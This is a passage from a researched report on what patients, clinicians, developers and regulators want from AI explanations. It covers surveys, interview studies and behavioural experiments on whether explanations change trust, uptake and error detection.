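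Fear that AI could replace human doctors fits the regional figures better. The share of patients who were "very worried" about this was lowest in Asia (18%), followed by Europe (31%) and Africa (32%), and highest in South America, Australia and North America (36% to 43%). The demand for explainable AI divides the regions in the same way. Patients may have thought that a doctor would still be in charge if they could understand how the decision was made, much as British poll respondents could ask for explanations only from humans by choosing the statement about human decisions. But with only six regions and twenty questions about AI, the answers to one question could easily match the demand for explainable AI by chance.

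Familiarity with AI also differs between countries. When Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for how much people in each country knew about AI, how capable they felt of using it and how many had received training, the link between democracy and acceptance shrank by about three-quarters. Much of the apparent effect of politics may therefore come from familiarity. Among the hospital patients, 83% of self-described AI experts had a positive view of AI in medicine, compared with 38% of those who had never heard of AI, but the preference for explainable systems was similar across levels of knowledge.

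Poor access to experts could make people want explanations less or more. A patient whose nearest specialist is a day's journey away may gladly accept an accurate system that gives no reasons, or she may want reasons more than a patient in a large city does, because she has no doctor to ask. A survey of people who are already in hospital can't show which effect is stronger.

*If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, by Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, reports interviews with community health workers who serve hard-to-reach areas of rural India. The workers had tried a prototype that predicts jaundice in newborns and explains its predictions. According to *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), which summarises earlier work with these health workers, even simple visual explanations led to widespread misunderstanding. Where nobody is available to help interpret an explanation, people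 may say they don't need one only because the ones they have seen were no use to them.

Some national differences may come from the questionnaire's wording. At one Berlin hospital, Busch and colleagues interviewed ten patients to check whether they understood the questionnaire, then piloted it on 100 more. A natural German word for a comprehensible decision is *nachvollziehbar*, which can mean that you can retrace the steps or that you find them reasonable. Keeping only one of these meanings in translation would slightly change the question. Spanish-speaking patients in North and South America probably read much the same wording, so a quirk of the Spanish version could have raised the figures for both.

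People in different countries also use rating scales differently, which researchers call response style. When asked for their general view of AI in medicine, 9% of African patients answered "extremely negative" and 20% "extremely positive", compared with 2% and 13% of European patients. Some of this may be real disagreement, and more of the African patients were in very poor health, which was associated with negative views. But African patients also chose the extremes more often than Europeans on the questions about trust. Asking patients to choose between an explainable and an opaque system avoids most of this problem because the question has no scale.

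Response style also complicates the findings about familiarity. People who tend to give high ratings will say that they are good at using AI and that they trust it. A country with many such people will look both more skilled and more trusting, even if neither is true.

### Designs that could separate the causes

Each of these causes predicts something different if researchers change one thing at a time.

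| Possible cause | A test |
|---|---|
| Habits of explanation | In each country, randomly give people an internalist or an externalist version of the same explanation |
| Trust in institutions | Vary who runs the system and who checks it |
| Familiarity with AI | Let a random half of participants use the system for a few weeks before they choose |
| Access to experts | Vary whether a doctor is available to answer questions |
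| Translation | Randomly assign bilingual people to one language or the other |
| Response style | Replace ratings with choices between systems that have stated error rates |

The patient survey could already be used to partly check whether translation affected the answers. Its authors include doctors in Madrid, Mexico City and Buenos Aires, and in both Portugal and Brazil. If patients in Madrid answered like those in Mexico City and unlike other Europeans, the language of the questionnaire would be a possible cause.

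Random assignment lets researchers compare the effect of an explanation in each country instead of the overall level of the ratings. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Koreans give a chatbot 5.0 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.2 with one, while Germans give it 4.0 and 4.6. The Koreans' higher ratings may only reflect a habit of rating generously. But if that habit adds the same amount to both of their ratings, subtracting one from the other removes it, which leaves an effect of 0.2 points in Korea and 0.6 in Germany. This doesn't work if the Koreans' ratings are already so close to the top of the scale that they have little room to rise.

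*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a design of this kind to study how humanlike a chatbot should be. More humanlike behaviour raised self-reported trust among Brazilians, while one version of the chatbot lowered it among Japanese participants. Participants also played a game in which they allocated points to the AI, with a real incentive to choose carefully. Across all countries combined, the more humanlike versions did not significantly increase trust in that game. The national differences came from exploratory analysis, but the same method would work well for studying explanations.

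Even if an explanation had clearly different effects in two countries, that wouldn't show that culture caused the difference, because any two countries differ in many ways at once. Studying more countries helps, but each one adds only a little. Kiss and Rosa-García covered 47 countries, the widest coverage they knew of, and warn that this number limits how many other causes they could take into account.

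Comparing people within one country can reveal more about why preferences vary. *Who Prefers AI to Humans?*, a 2021 survey of 1,042 urban residents of China, links preferences for AI or human credit evaluation to people's knowledge and political connections. Migrants are particularly useful to study because they may keep the habits of explanation they grew up with while living under new institutions. Peters and Carman recommend recording each participant's nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, home language and individualism separately, then testing which best predicts how people respond to an explanation. If Korean migrants in Germany answered like other Germans, upbringing would be an unlikely cause of the difference between the two countries, though people who choose to emigrate may not have been typical Koreans in the first place.

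## What doctors, developers and officials ask for

Most people in the surveys so far were imagining a decision about themselves. Doctors who act on an AI system's advice, and officials who sign refusal letters, have to answer for decisions about other people. They also ask for explanations, but when interviewers press them on what they mean, many describe test results, a list of the system's weaknesses, or a measure of its confidence, rather than reasons.

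### The Stanford survey of 1981

Physicians put explanation first long before modern AI. For *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians what a computer program that gives medical advice should be able to do. Shortliffe had earlier built MYCIN, which recommended treatment for infections by applying hundreds of hand-written rules and could show which rules it had applied. The physicians rated fifteen statements from −2 to +2, with a positive number meaning they considered the ability important. Seven of the fifteen statements show the pattern.

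| The program should... (slightly reworded) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show that it understands its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

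Physicians rated explanation highest of the abilities in Teach and Shortliffe's questionnaire, and they agreed about it more closely than about any other statement. Their ratings don't show that they valued explanation more than accuracy, because the questionnaire asked only about perfect accuracy. A physician who thinks it unreasonable to demand that a program never misdiagnose anyone may still insist that it be right as often as a specialist. The questionnaire also didn't ask physicians to trade one ability for another. Teach and Shortliffe wrote that physicians would reject a program that "dogmatically offers advice", even an impressively accurate one, which may be true, but these ratings don't establish it.

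The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts. Eighty-five of the physicians had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were the 41% who answered a letter sent to Stanford faculty and local doctors with ties to the university. Half of the course's participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, and the average rating across all fifteen statements had risen from 0.44 to 0.72. Researchers who built such programs taught the course, so participants may have learned to ask for what their teachers were working on. But physicians with and without computing experience made much the same demands.

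### Reasons, confidence and known limits

A modern AI system usually can't list the rules behind its advice because nobody wrote any. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto about two imaginary tools: an alarm that predicts cardiac arrest in intensive care, and a score that ranks emergency patients by urgency. In both scenarios, the tool flagged a patient the clinician wasn't worried about.

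All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinical facts the tool relied on, so that they could compare its reasoning with their own and justify their next steps to patients and colleagues. One junior clinician said that a bare number would carry less weight in a decision. The clinicians also wanted to know how certain the tool was and what it had missed, such as part of a patient's history, though neither would explain the warning. They suggested that the tool might stay silent unless it was very sure, because staff already face too many alarms. They would accept a less accurate tool if it was clear why it fell short. In an emergency, they had little interest in seeing similar past cases, another common form of AI explanation.

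A confidence score is more like evidence that a system works than an explanation, though Tonekaboni and colleagues count it as a kind of explanation and the clinicians evidently did too. A hospital can check such scores against results without knowing how the model reaches them.

Larger surveys also mix the two kinds of request. Hekler and Buettner cite an American Medical Association study of nearly 1,200 physicians, more than 90% of whom wanted information on validation. That covered how the AI makes decisions, as well as evidence that it works, performance figures and how its makers deal with bias. Such evidence is often limited. By a count Hekler and Buettner also cite, developers had tested only 22 of 521 authorised US devices in randomised trials. Even so, the share of physicians using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, though some of them may use it only for paperwork.

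Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 204 US oncologists about who must be able to explain an AI model before a clinic uses it to help choose treatments. Only 8% thought it was enough for researchers to be able to explain it, while 85% said oncologists must be able to. Although 77% felt responsible for protecting patients from biased AI, only 28% were confident that they could tell how representative a model's training data were. To judge that, they would need a description of the data as well as an explanation of the model.

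### When accuracy would be enough

Other interviews suggest that many clinicians would accept AI results without an explanation if they could trust them. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Most did not particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its reading, as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less", because staff already had too much to take in.

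That condition is demanding. The same clinicians distrusted the ECG software they already had, which one called "wildly inaccurate", and some had learned in training to ignore it. They were describing what they would accept from a much better machine. The interviewers also defined explainability as fully understanding every step an algorithm takes to produce its output, which few people would want in the middle of a shift. Yet the clinicians liked seeing ECGs with the relevant part coloured in, which explains a single output and takes a second or two to read. One said the colour added weight to the machine's conclusion because it showed what the machine had detected.

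The task may matter too. A doctor can check a machine's reading of an ECG by looking at the ECG, but she has less to check when the machine predicts that a patient's heart will stop in the next few minutes. This may be why the Toronto clinicians were keener on explanations.

*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about devices that read brain signals and adjust electrical stimulation in response. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm. Seven stressed the need for firm safety limits, for example to prevent a device from doing something dangerous while the patient was driving. Four wanted to know whether the training data covered the full range of symptoms they see. Without prompting, only three brought up formal explanation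 methods, such as rankings of the most important factors. Some compared AI to existing brain stimulation, which helps patients even though nobody fully understands how.

One of these clinicians also described a case that suggests why reasons may matter even to people who don't ask for them. In a project with a start-up, a hormone level turned out to be a significant factor in a model's predictions, and the data scientist liked the result. The clinician called it "complete nonsense", because the hormone level only showed that a patient was taking a drug that doctors gave to the very sick. Ordinary accuracy tests might well have missed the problem, since the hormone level would predict outcomes as long as doctors kept prescribing the drug in the same way. Catching it required someone who knew the drug and could see what the model relied on.

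For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care, who valued explanations most in complicated or unfamiliar cases. One nurse said that a recommendation to move a patient to another bed needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which is easy to confuse with chronic lung disease. Another thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

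Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first and matter less as staff get to know a tool. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, because none of the participants had used an AI decision tool. Eleven had used only decision tools without AI, and the other three had used no computerised decision tools.

The participants also saw two lists of factors behind the same alert, each from a different explanation method. For one patient, only one of the lists included the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm. Participants didn't mind the disagreement much as long as the alert was right. Every alert in the exercise was right, but a nurse on a ward has to decide what to do before she knows whether an alert is right.

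Clinicians who do want reasons seem to want simple ones they can check against their own thinking. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, compared three ways of explaining predictions about which Covid-19 patients needed a hospital bed. They preferred SHAP, which divides a score among the factors behind it, because it was simple. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* reports that perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, preferred decision trees to probability charts and counterfactual explanations. One liked that a tree "allows me to construct my own decision making as well". Counterfactual explanations show what would have changed the outcome, which is useful to a refused borrower, but someone supervising a machine mostly needs to know whether to follow its advice.

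### What clinicians give up, and what interviews can't count

Choice experiments make people set priorities, whereas interviews let them ask for everything at once. Seven of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed involved health professionals, and three of those included explainability as a feature. Effectiveness mattered most in all three, which covered 91 US primary care providers, 66 US radiologists and 82 Australian radiation oncology professionals. In the four studies without explainability, the most important feature was the system's speed, how it presented results or how clinicians interacted with it.

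*Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning*, the Australian experiment by Lewandowska, Street and colleagues, measured preferences in time. According to Zhang and colleagues, respondents valued keeping accuracy at its current level instead of letting it fall at 111 minutes, and having AI assist them instead of working autonomously at 32 minutes. Unlike the Danish survey, the experiment offered AI that was worse than current practice, which probably helped accuracy rank first. But the options offered can't explain why the German dermatologists favoured accuracy when their patients favoured explanation.

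It is hard to tell from the interviews how common any of these wishes are. In Toronto, Britain and Australia, the researchers found participants through their own contacts, mailing lists and word of mouth, and the Toronto clinicians already knew about AI tools. Three of the 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland mentioned formal explanation methods. Even if those 20 had been a random sample, the true share of clinicians who would mention them could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Others might also have said yes if asked directly.

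Small interview studies are better at discovering what people might need. If one clinician in five has a certain concern, a random group of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one who shares it. But most of the people in these studies described their needs before they had used the system, and a month of false alarms could change their minds. Such interviews also can't show whether explanations work. Participants in the Toronto study were talking about imaginary tools, yet Hekler and Buettner cite it as evidence that technical explanations don't increase physicians' understanding and trust.

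### Developers, companies and officials

In March 2019, a month after the British citizens' juries, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute held three roundtables in London. One was for data scientists and researchers, one for senior executives, and one for data protection officers, lawyers and consultants.

Developers need explanations mainly to find faults. Participants at the roundtables considered this important for every kind of system, whereas the jurors worried about bias mostly in hiring and policing. One of the clinicians who worked with brain stimulation thought that engineers should verify how the technology had reached a result, since they would have to repair it. A developer has to compare many outputs to find faults.

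The data scientists also wanted the explanations given to affected people to justify decisions truthfully. They objected to explanations that only list a decision's causes or misrepresent it to appease someone. The difference between a cause and a justification matters to anyone who has to defend a decision. If the bank's system marked our loan applicant down for her postcode, the postcode is a cause of the refusal but may be a poor justification for it.

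Executives thought that organisations could explain their systems, and that some blamed technical difficulty when the real obstacle was cost. Participants also saw a risk that detailed explanations could alarm customers, give away trade secrets, reveal other people's data or help people to game the system. One person at the data scientists' roundtable pointed out that more people would use their rights if they knew more about them, which some organisations might not welcome.

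Many organisations hadn't settled who was responsible for explaining a decision. Some left it to their legal or compliance staff, some spread it across the organisation, and others hadn't assigned it to anyone. Buying a system from another company made this harder. The doctors' survey points to a similar gap, since 91% of the oncologists held AI developers responsible for legal problems with AI, but only 47% thought physicians shared responsibility.

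A public official may have to defend a decision to the person it harmed. European data protection law, which applied in Britain at the time, entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with serious effects, and let them contest the outcome. An official who doesn't know why a system refused someone a benefit can do little about a complaint except assess the case again from the start.

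Participants disagreed about how good an AI explanation has to be. Some agreed with the jurors that it should resemble a human one. Others wanted a higher standard, because people tend to give explanations that make themselves look good and don't reflect how they decided. The roundtables probably reveal more about companies than about government, because the private sector outnumbered the public sector by 43 to nine.

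### Regulators and auditors

According to Hekler and Buettner, the EU's AI Act classes most medical AI as high-risk and requires instructions that cover a system's accuracy, known risks, performance for specific groups of patients and the data it needs. The instructions must also cover any technical means of explaining its outputs. Most of these requirements concern evidence and known limits rather than reasons for individual outputs. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 calls transparency and explainability "important factors" but doesn't require them.

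After the roundtables, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute also planned guidance that would cover much more than explanations for individuals, including who is responsible for what, the quality of the training data, the choice of model and keeping an audit trail. Auditors often arrive long after a decision, so they depend on such records. These documents show what regulators require from others, which may differ from what an inspector finds most useful on a visit.

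### The groups compared

Researchers have mostly asked people what they want and why. They have much less often asked how frequently people want it or what they would accept instead, so the last two columns of this table are partly inference. The final row draws on the surveys and juries in earlier sections.

| Group | What it wants explained | Purpose | How often | What it might accept instead |
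|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | The facts behind an output; confidence; known limits | Deciding whether to act; answering to patients and colleagues | When an output is surprising or a case is complex, and more often with a new tool | Proven accuracy and firm safety limits |
| Developers | What drives outputs across many cases | Finding faults and bias | While building a system and after failures | Very little, since a test can reveal a fault without locating it |
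| Companies that deploy AI | Enough to show that decisions are lawful and fair | Complying with the law; handling complaints | Before launch and after a complaint | Test results and clear responsibility |
| Officials | A justification for one decision | Defending or correcting it | Whenever someone contests a decision | A fresh decision by a person who can give reasons |
| Regulators and auditors | General workings, limits and performance by group | Checking compliance | At approval and inspection | Records and independent tests |
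| Affected people | Reasons they can dispute or act on | Contesting a decision; doing better next time | Mainly after a bad outcome | In medicine, accuracy and a responsible doctor |

### Do professionals overestimate what patients want?

Van der Veer and colleagues concluded from the juries' votes that the public may value explanations in health care less than professionals often assume. Testing this would require comparing what professionals think patients want with what patients do want. But the survey they discuss asked 170 physicians about their own preferences. It found that 88% preferred explainable AI to unexplainable AI when they didn't have to give up any accuracy for it. The researchers point out that physicians are often accountable for decisions and may want to explain them to patients, while patients are used to relying on someone else's judgement.

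When researchers have asked professionals whether patients need to understand AI, the answer has mostly been no. Only 23% of the US oncologists surveyed by Hantel and colleagues said that patients, too, must be able to explain an AI model that helps to choose treatments, and 14% said so for models that predict how a patient's illness will develop. Yet when the AI recommended a different treatment from their own, the most common response, at 37%, was to present both and let the patient decide, and knowing the reasons for each recommendation would help a patient do that.

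Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues asked their 23 clinicians whether patients would prefer explainable AI, and got mixed answers. Most said patients don't usually see their ECG or help interpret it. One had found that explaining things made patients more anxious "nine times out of ten". Others felt a duty to tell patients when an algorithm had contributed to a decision. In Germany and Switzerland, one clinician thought the AI and its training data were irrelevant to 99.9% of patients. At the British roundtables, participants suggested that an explanation may matter more to a health professional than to the patient, and generally thought the jurors' demands were modest.

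If anything, these professionals may underestimate the demand, since 70% of hospital patients in the 43-country survey chose the explainable system. But those patients weren't told how much accuracy they would lose, and the oncologists were judging what patients must be able to explain, which is a stricter test than what patients would like. The claim also covers researchers, who may assume more public demand than doctors do. Researchers could easily test the claim directly by showing doctors the three systems from the juries and asking them to guess how many of the 36 jurors chose the unexplained one for diagnosing strokes (31 did).

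## What people do when explanations are on offer

Clinicians can ask for an explanation in an interview without giving anything up. Other researchers have given people tasks with money at stake and recorded what they do. Explanations seem to matter less in these experiments. They don't reliably persuade people to follow an AI's advice, and many people skip them when they can. But the number of people who open an explanation is also a poor measure of how useful it is.

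### Taking advice from an AI that explains itself

In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024), 609 college graduates ran an imaginary bread shop. In each round they ordered loaves before knowing how many they would sell, and their bonus depended on the shop's profits. For 30 rounds, all but a control group also saw an order recommended by an algorithm, which they could accept or ignore. Participants would have made about 10% more profit by always following the recommendations, and only 52 of them beat the algorithm. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the algorithm.

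| What participants saw | Rounds in which they took the advice | Trust in AI afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General information about AI only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why the algorithm recommends what it does | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates a recommendation, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| The algorithm's running profits beside their own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

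People who got both explanations took the advice almost ten percentage points less often than people who got neither. The step-by-step explanation alone lowered uptake by about five points, a drop that could be due to chance. Based on participants' comments, Altintas and colleagues think people who could follow the calculation came to believe they could do it better themselves.

Seeing the algorithm's profits raised trust by three-quarters of a point but had no clear effect on uptake. A running total of profits is evidence that the system works rather than an explanation of how it works. Most of this group also joined the study four months after the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

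Half the shops had steady demand, between 450 and 550 loaves a day, and half had erratic demand, between 50 and 950. People with erratic demand took the advice more often (48% of rounds against 38%) but ended up trusting AI a full point less. They may have doubted the algorithm but doubted themselves even more. They also had more to gain, since always following the advice would have raised their profits by 27%, compared with 3% in the steady shops.

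Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, got a similar result with a larger sample and a different task. They asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, first alone and then after seeing an AI's prediction. Accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to $5. Some participants saw a chart of the facts that had influenced the AI's prediction, some learned after each prediction what the couple had decided, and some got both.

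Finding out the results moved people towards the AI's predictions by about 0.3 standard deviations. The charts moved them by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four estimates was clearly distinguishable from zero. Ahn and colleagues rightly conclude that explanations did not robustly increase trust, but all four estimates were positive, so the charts may well have had a small effect.

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) tested how people react when advice suddenly turns out to be terrible, which neither of the earlier experiments shows. In a game, 449 people ran a lemonade stand for small sums of real money. An adviser gave perfect recommendations for several days, then told everyone to make ten cups on a day when none sold. Everyone got the same quality of advice, and only the sentence introducing it differed.

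While the advice was perfect, the wording made little difference. After the failure, uptake fell by 41% among people who had been given no explanation of the algorithm (from roughly 92% to 54%). It fell by 16% among those who had read that the algorithm used data from other stands, their own past sales and market demand. Among those who had read that it was 90% certain, uptake fell by 21%, perhaps because they had expected an occasional mistake. These differences are barely statistically significant, and a single sentence can explain very little. Still, they suggest that an explanation can matter after a mistake even if it made little difference before.

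On the last day of the game, Ben David and colleagues asked the same players how much they would offer to pay for the advice. Those who had received any kind of explanation offered an average of 1.8 coins and those who had received none offered 1.0, a difference of about one and a half US cents. Because the game was ending, these offers may have been closer to survey answers than to purchases. A few days earlier, players had gained a button that let the adviser decide for them without showing its recommendation, and the share who used the advice in either form rose from 66% to 94%. Many players were apparently happy to follow the advice without seeing it or the reasons for it.

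### Systems that staff can second-guess

Something like the bread shop result also appeared at a real company. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees who decide how many of each product to send to a fashion company's shops. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. For half the decisions, the recommendation came from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, which anyone could check. For the other half, it came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

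Employees accepted more recommendations from the opaque model, which they couldn't check, than from the simple one. When the simple model suggested something odd, they came up with a reason why it had gone wrong and overruled it, often mistakenly. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". The researchers think it also mattered that employees knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. An opaque model sent from head office without that backing might have done worse.

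Overruling a system less often is not always an improvement. Someone who notices that a forecast leaves out next week's street festival should overrule it. Explanations may lead people to accept more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

At Zara, another fashion retailer, managers often overrode the prices a tool recommended, especially when they had too many recommendations to check. IESE Business School reports that the company began showing managers how much revenue their decisions had brought in, and made those figures easier to interpret. As in the bread shop, the company was explaining the results rather than the algorithm. Afterward, the managers who had overridden the tool the most followed it more.

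Sometimes, though, people do avoid a system because they don't understand it. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Making sense of recommendations* that a computer predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends and even family did. People were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought they understood better how a human picks a joke. Few people could explain how a friend knows what will make them laugh, so they may have been missing a feeling of understanding more than actual knowledge of the process.

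This appears to contradict the finding from Tapestry that understanding the model made people use it less. One possible reason is that the Tapestry employees did this work every day and had their own opinions about each shop, so they could see where they disagreed with a readable model. Someone choosing a source of jokes has no such expertise. If that is right, explanations could attract newcomers to a system and make experienced staff more willing to overrule it.

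### Who chooses to look

In most of these studies, people got an explanation whether they wanted it or not. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) let participants choose. They acted as loan officers for a private US lender that would issue real $10,000 loans, and considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. About 80% chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

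Some participants earned a bonus if the borrowers repaid. They were more eager than the others to see the ratings but more likely to skip the explanation, particularly when they knew it might involve race and gender. In one version, the gap was about ten percentage points. It almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, so a wish to avoid reading doesn't fully explain why these participants skipped the explanation. Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), lists the arbitrary detail as whether a phone number was odd or even.

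Participants had a reason not to look at the explanation. When it revealed that the AI had marked someone down for being female or non-white, they were more likely to override the AI's recommendation, even though following it was more profitable. A loan officer who never opens the explanation can follow the AI and keep her chance of a bonus without finding out that she is going along with discrimination. Chan considers the results consistent with "willful ignorance".

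A participant's answers affected real borrowers only if the lender randomly drew those answers, so each participant could assume that hers probably wouldn't count. A working loan officer would also have a manager and the law to worry about. More than half of all participants skipped the explanation, so a ten-point gap accounts for only a small part of the skipping. Many people may have thought that the explanation wouldn't help them.

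Chan's second experiment suggests they could have been wrong about that. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid, and could bid for an explanation of the AI's "high risk" label. Unlike respondents to the German survey about AI assistants, they were making a purchase that could affect their earnings. The borrower had been out of work for two years, and the explanation would show whether that gap had led to the label. After a first round of bids, participants learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

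This news should have made the explanation worth more. If the AI had chosen the label because of the gap, it had probably misjudged the borrower, but if it had another reason, the warning still stood. Participants needed the explanation to know which was true. Yet the average bid fell by 25.6%, as if people thought they now knew enough. Bids rose only when the researchers walked participants through the reasoning, in which case they rose by 23.7%. People's bids for an explanation can therefore be a poor guide to its value, even its value to them.

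People may also pay for an explanation they can't use, because they are curious. *Value of AI Explanations*, a registered plan for an experiment on loan predictions, separates curiosity from the desire for accuracy by varying when winning bidders see the explanation. Some see it before they make their final prediction and others only after they can no longer change it, so any money the second group bids must be for something other than accuracy.

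### Everyday products and legal rights

People seem only modestly curious about explanations when little is at stake. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, asked 14 people to keep a diary for two weeks about the everyday adaptive systems they used. The diary keepers wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. In separate interviews with 21 people, most expected reading an explanation to take more effort than it was worth.

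People have more questions about online advertisements. In Lee, Logas and colleagues' *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?*, 60 people installed a browser extension that asked them about ads they had just seen. Over four weeks, they wanted to know why they had seen about 30% of 4,251 ads. Their suspicions predicted whether they wanted an explanation better than any measurable feature of the ad. Some people, for instance, suspected that their devices had overheard a conversation and wanted to know whether that was true.

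Answering yes to a pop-up question takes less effort than looking for an explanation, so 30% is probably well above the share of ads that people would investigate. On Facebook, they would have to open a three-dot menu in the corner of the ad to find "Why am I seeing this ad?" (Meta, *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, 2023). There appear to be no public figures for how many people do so. Even if there were, a low number could be due as much to the menu's design as to a lack of interest in explanations. *Improving Findability and Actionability of Privacy Controls for Online Behavioral Advertising* describes platforms' privacy controls for ads as hard to understand, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which users didn't know that ad explanations existed.

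Many chatbots now let people click to see some of the text they generate while working out an answer, but there seems to be no public figure for how often people do this either. OpenAI publishes data on the topics people bring to ChatGPT and the kind of help they request, but those categories don't show whether anyone opened the reasoning. The closest figure comes from Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025), which reported that only one in four paying users chose the slower "thinking" version of GPT-5 after its release. Those users presumably wanted a better answer, and may never have read how the model got there.

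The use of legal rights is better documented. Eurobarometer's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019) surveyed 27,524 people in March 2019, ten months after the EU's data protection law took effect. It found that 41% had heard of the right to have a say when decisions are automated. The rights people had used most were to object to direct marketing (24%), to see their data (18%) and to correct it (16%). The right concerning automated decisions was not in the top three, so at most 16% can have used it.

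That doesn't mean people who had the chance to use it turned it down. Nearly everyone gets unwanted marketing, but a fully automated decision with serious effects is much rarer, and the person affected may not know that a computer made it. Having a say is also broader than getting an explanation. To measure demand properly, we would need to know how many people received such a decision, how many of them knew they could ask about it, and how many asked.

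### Why a rarely used explanation can be worth having

People may treat explanations much as they treat receipts. Most people throw their receipts away without looking at them, but would object if shops stopped giving them out. A receipt is useful mainly when something goes wrong, and nobody knows in advance which one they will need. Similarly, an applicant who gets her loan has little reason to ask how the bank decided, so a researcher who measured interest by counting clicks would classify her as uninterested.

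An explanation can also help people who never ask for one. Suppose our bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year, and a software update makes its scoring system understate everyone's monthly income by about a fifth. Only 200 of the refused applicants ask for the reasons. The bank sends each of them a letter with the main facts behind the decision, and nearly all of them skim it. But one woman notices that the letter lists her income as $3,200 a month, when she told the bank $4,000. She complains, the bank finds the fault, and when it rescores all 10,000 applications, 600 of those people qualify.

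If people who ask are no more likely than the others to have qualified, only about 12 of those 600 had requested an explanation, and the other 588 benefit from a letter they never saw. A manager who looked at the usage figures beforehand would have concluded that 98% of applicants didn't care and that the letters hardly changed anything. If each letter costs $50, the bank has spent $10,000, or about $17 for every person who now gets a loan. No single applicant would have had much reason to pay for the letters, because most of the benefit would have gone to strangers.

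The example depends, however, on how many affected people read a letter. If each reader has a 1% chance of spotting the error, 200 letters give an 87% chance that somebody will. A small lender that sends only 20 letters has an 18% chance. And if the fault affects just 50 of the 10,000 applicants, we would expect only one of them to ask, and the chance that anyone finds it drops to about 1%. So when requests are rare, readers are more likely to catch a fault that affects everyone than one that affects a few, especially if those few are people who seldom complain.

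Whether the mistake comes to light also depends on the letter. One that said only "insufficient income" would have hidden it, and so would one that quoted the figure from her form instead of the figure the system used. The complaint also has to reach someone who will investigate the system, not just correct her file. The bank could have found the same fault by checking 200 applications against payslips itself, possibly for less money. So explanations can be very valuable even if few people use them, but they may not be the cheapest way to get that value.

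Finally, the bank may act differently because applicants can ask for explanations, even before anyone does. It might remove postcodes from its model if it would be embarrassed to tell an applicant that hers counted against her. Applicants would then have less to discover, and an outsider might take the lack of complaints as proof that nobody had needed explanations.

Chan's lending experiment gives this idea some indirect support, since people who learned that the AI penalised women and non-white borrowers were more likely to overrule it. But participants with a bonus at stake were the most likely to avoid finding this out. Explanations will probably constrain lenders more if applicants can demand them than if loan officers can choose whether to open them. A direct test would compare the facts that lenders' models use before and after applicants gain the right to ask for explanations.

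## Whether the explanations people like help them catch errors

The woman could spot the bank's mistake because her letter gave a figure she could check against her payslip. Most explanations researchers have tested offer less to check. On average, people who get an explanation with an AI's advice trust the AI somewhat more, but their decisions are only slightly better. In some experiments they followed wrong advice more often than people who got the advice alone, and in one they rated explanations of wrong answers as highly as explanations of right ones.

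### How researchers count caught errors

In the usual experiment, people make similar decisions alone, with an AI's advice, and with the advice plus an explanation. The researchers know the right answers and include some cases the AI gets wrong. The difference in accuracy between deciding alone and deciding with advice shows the effect of the advice, and any further difference shows what the explanation adds.

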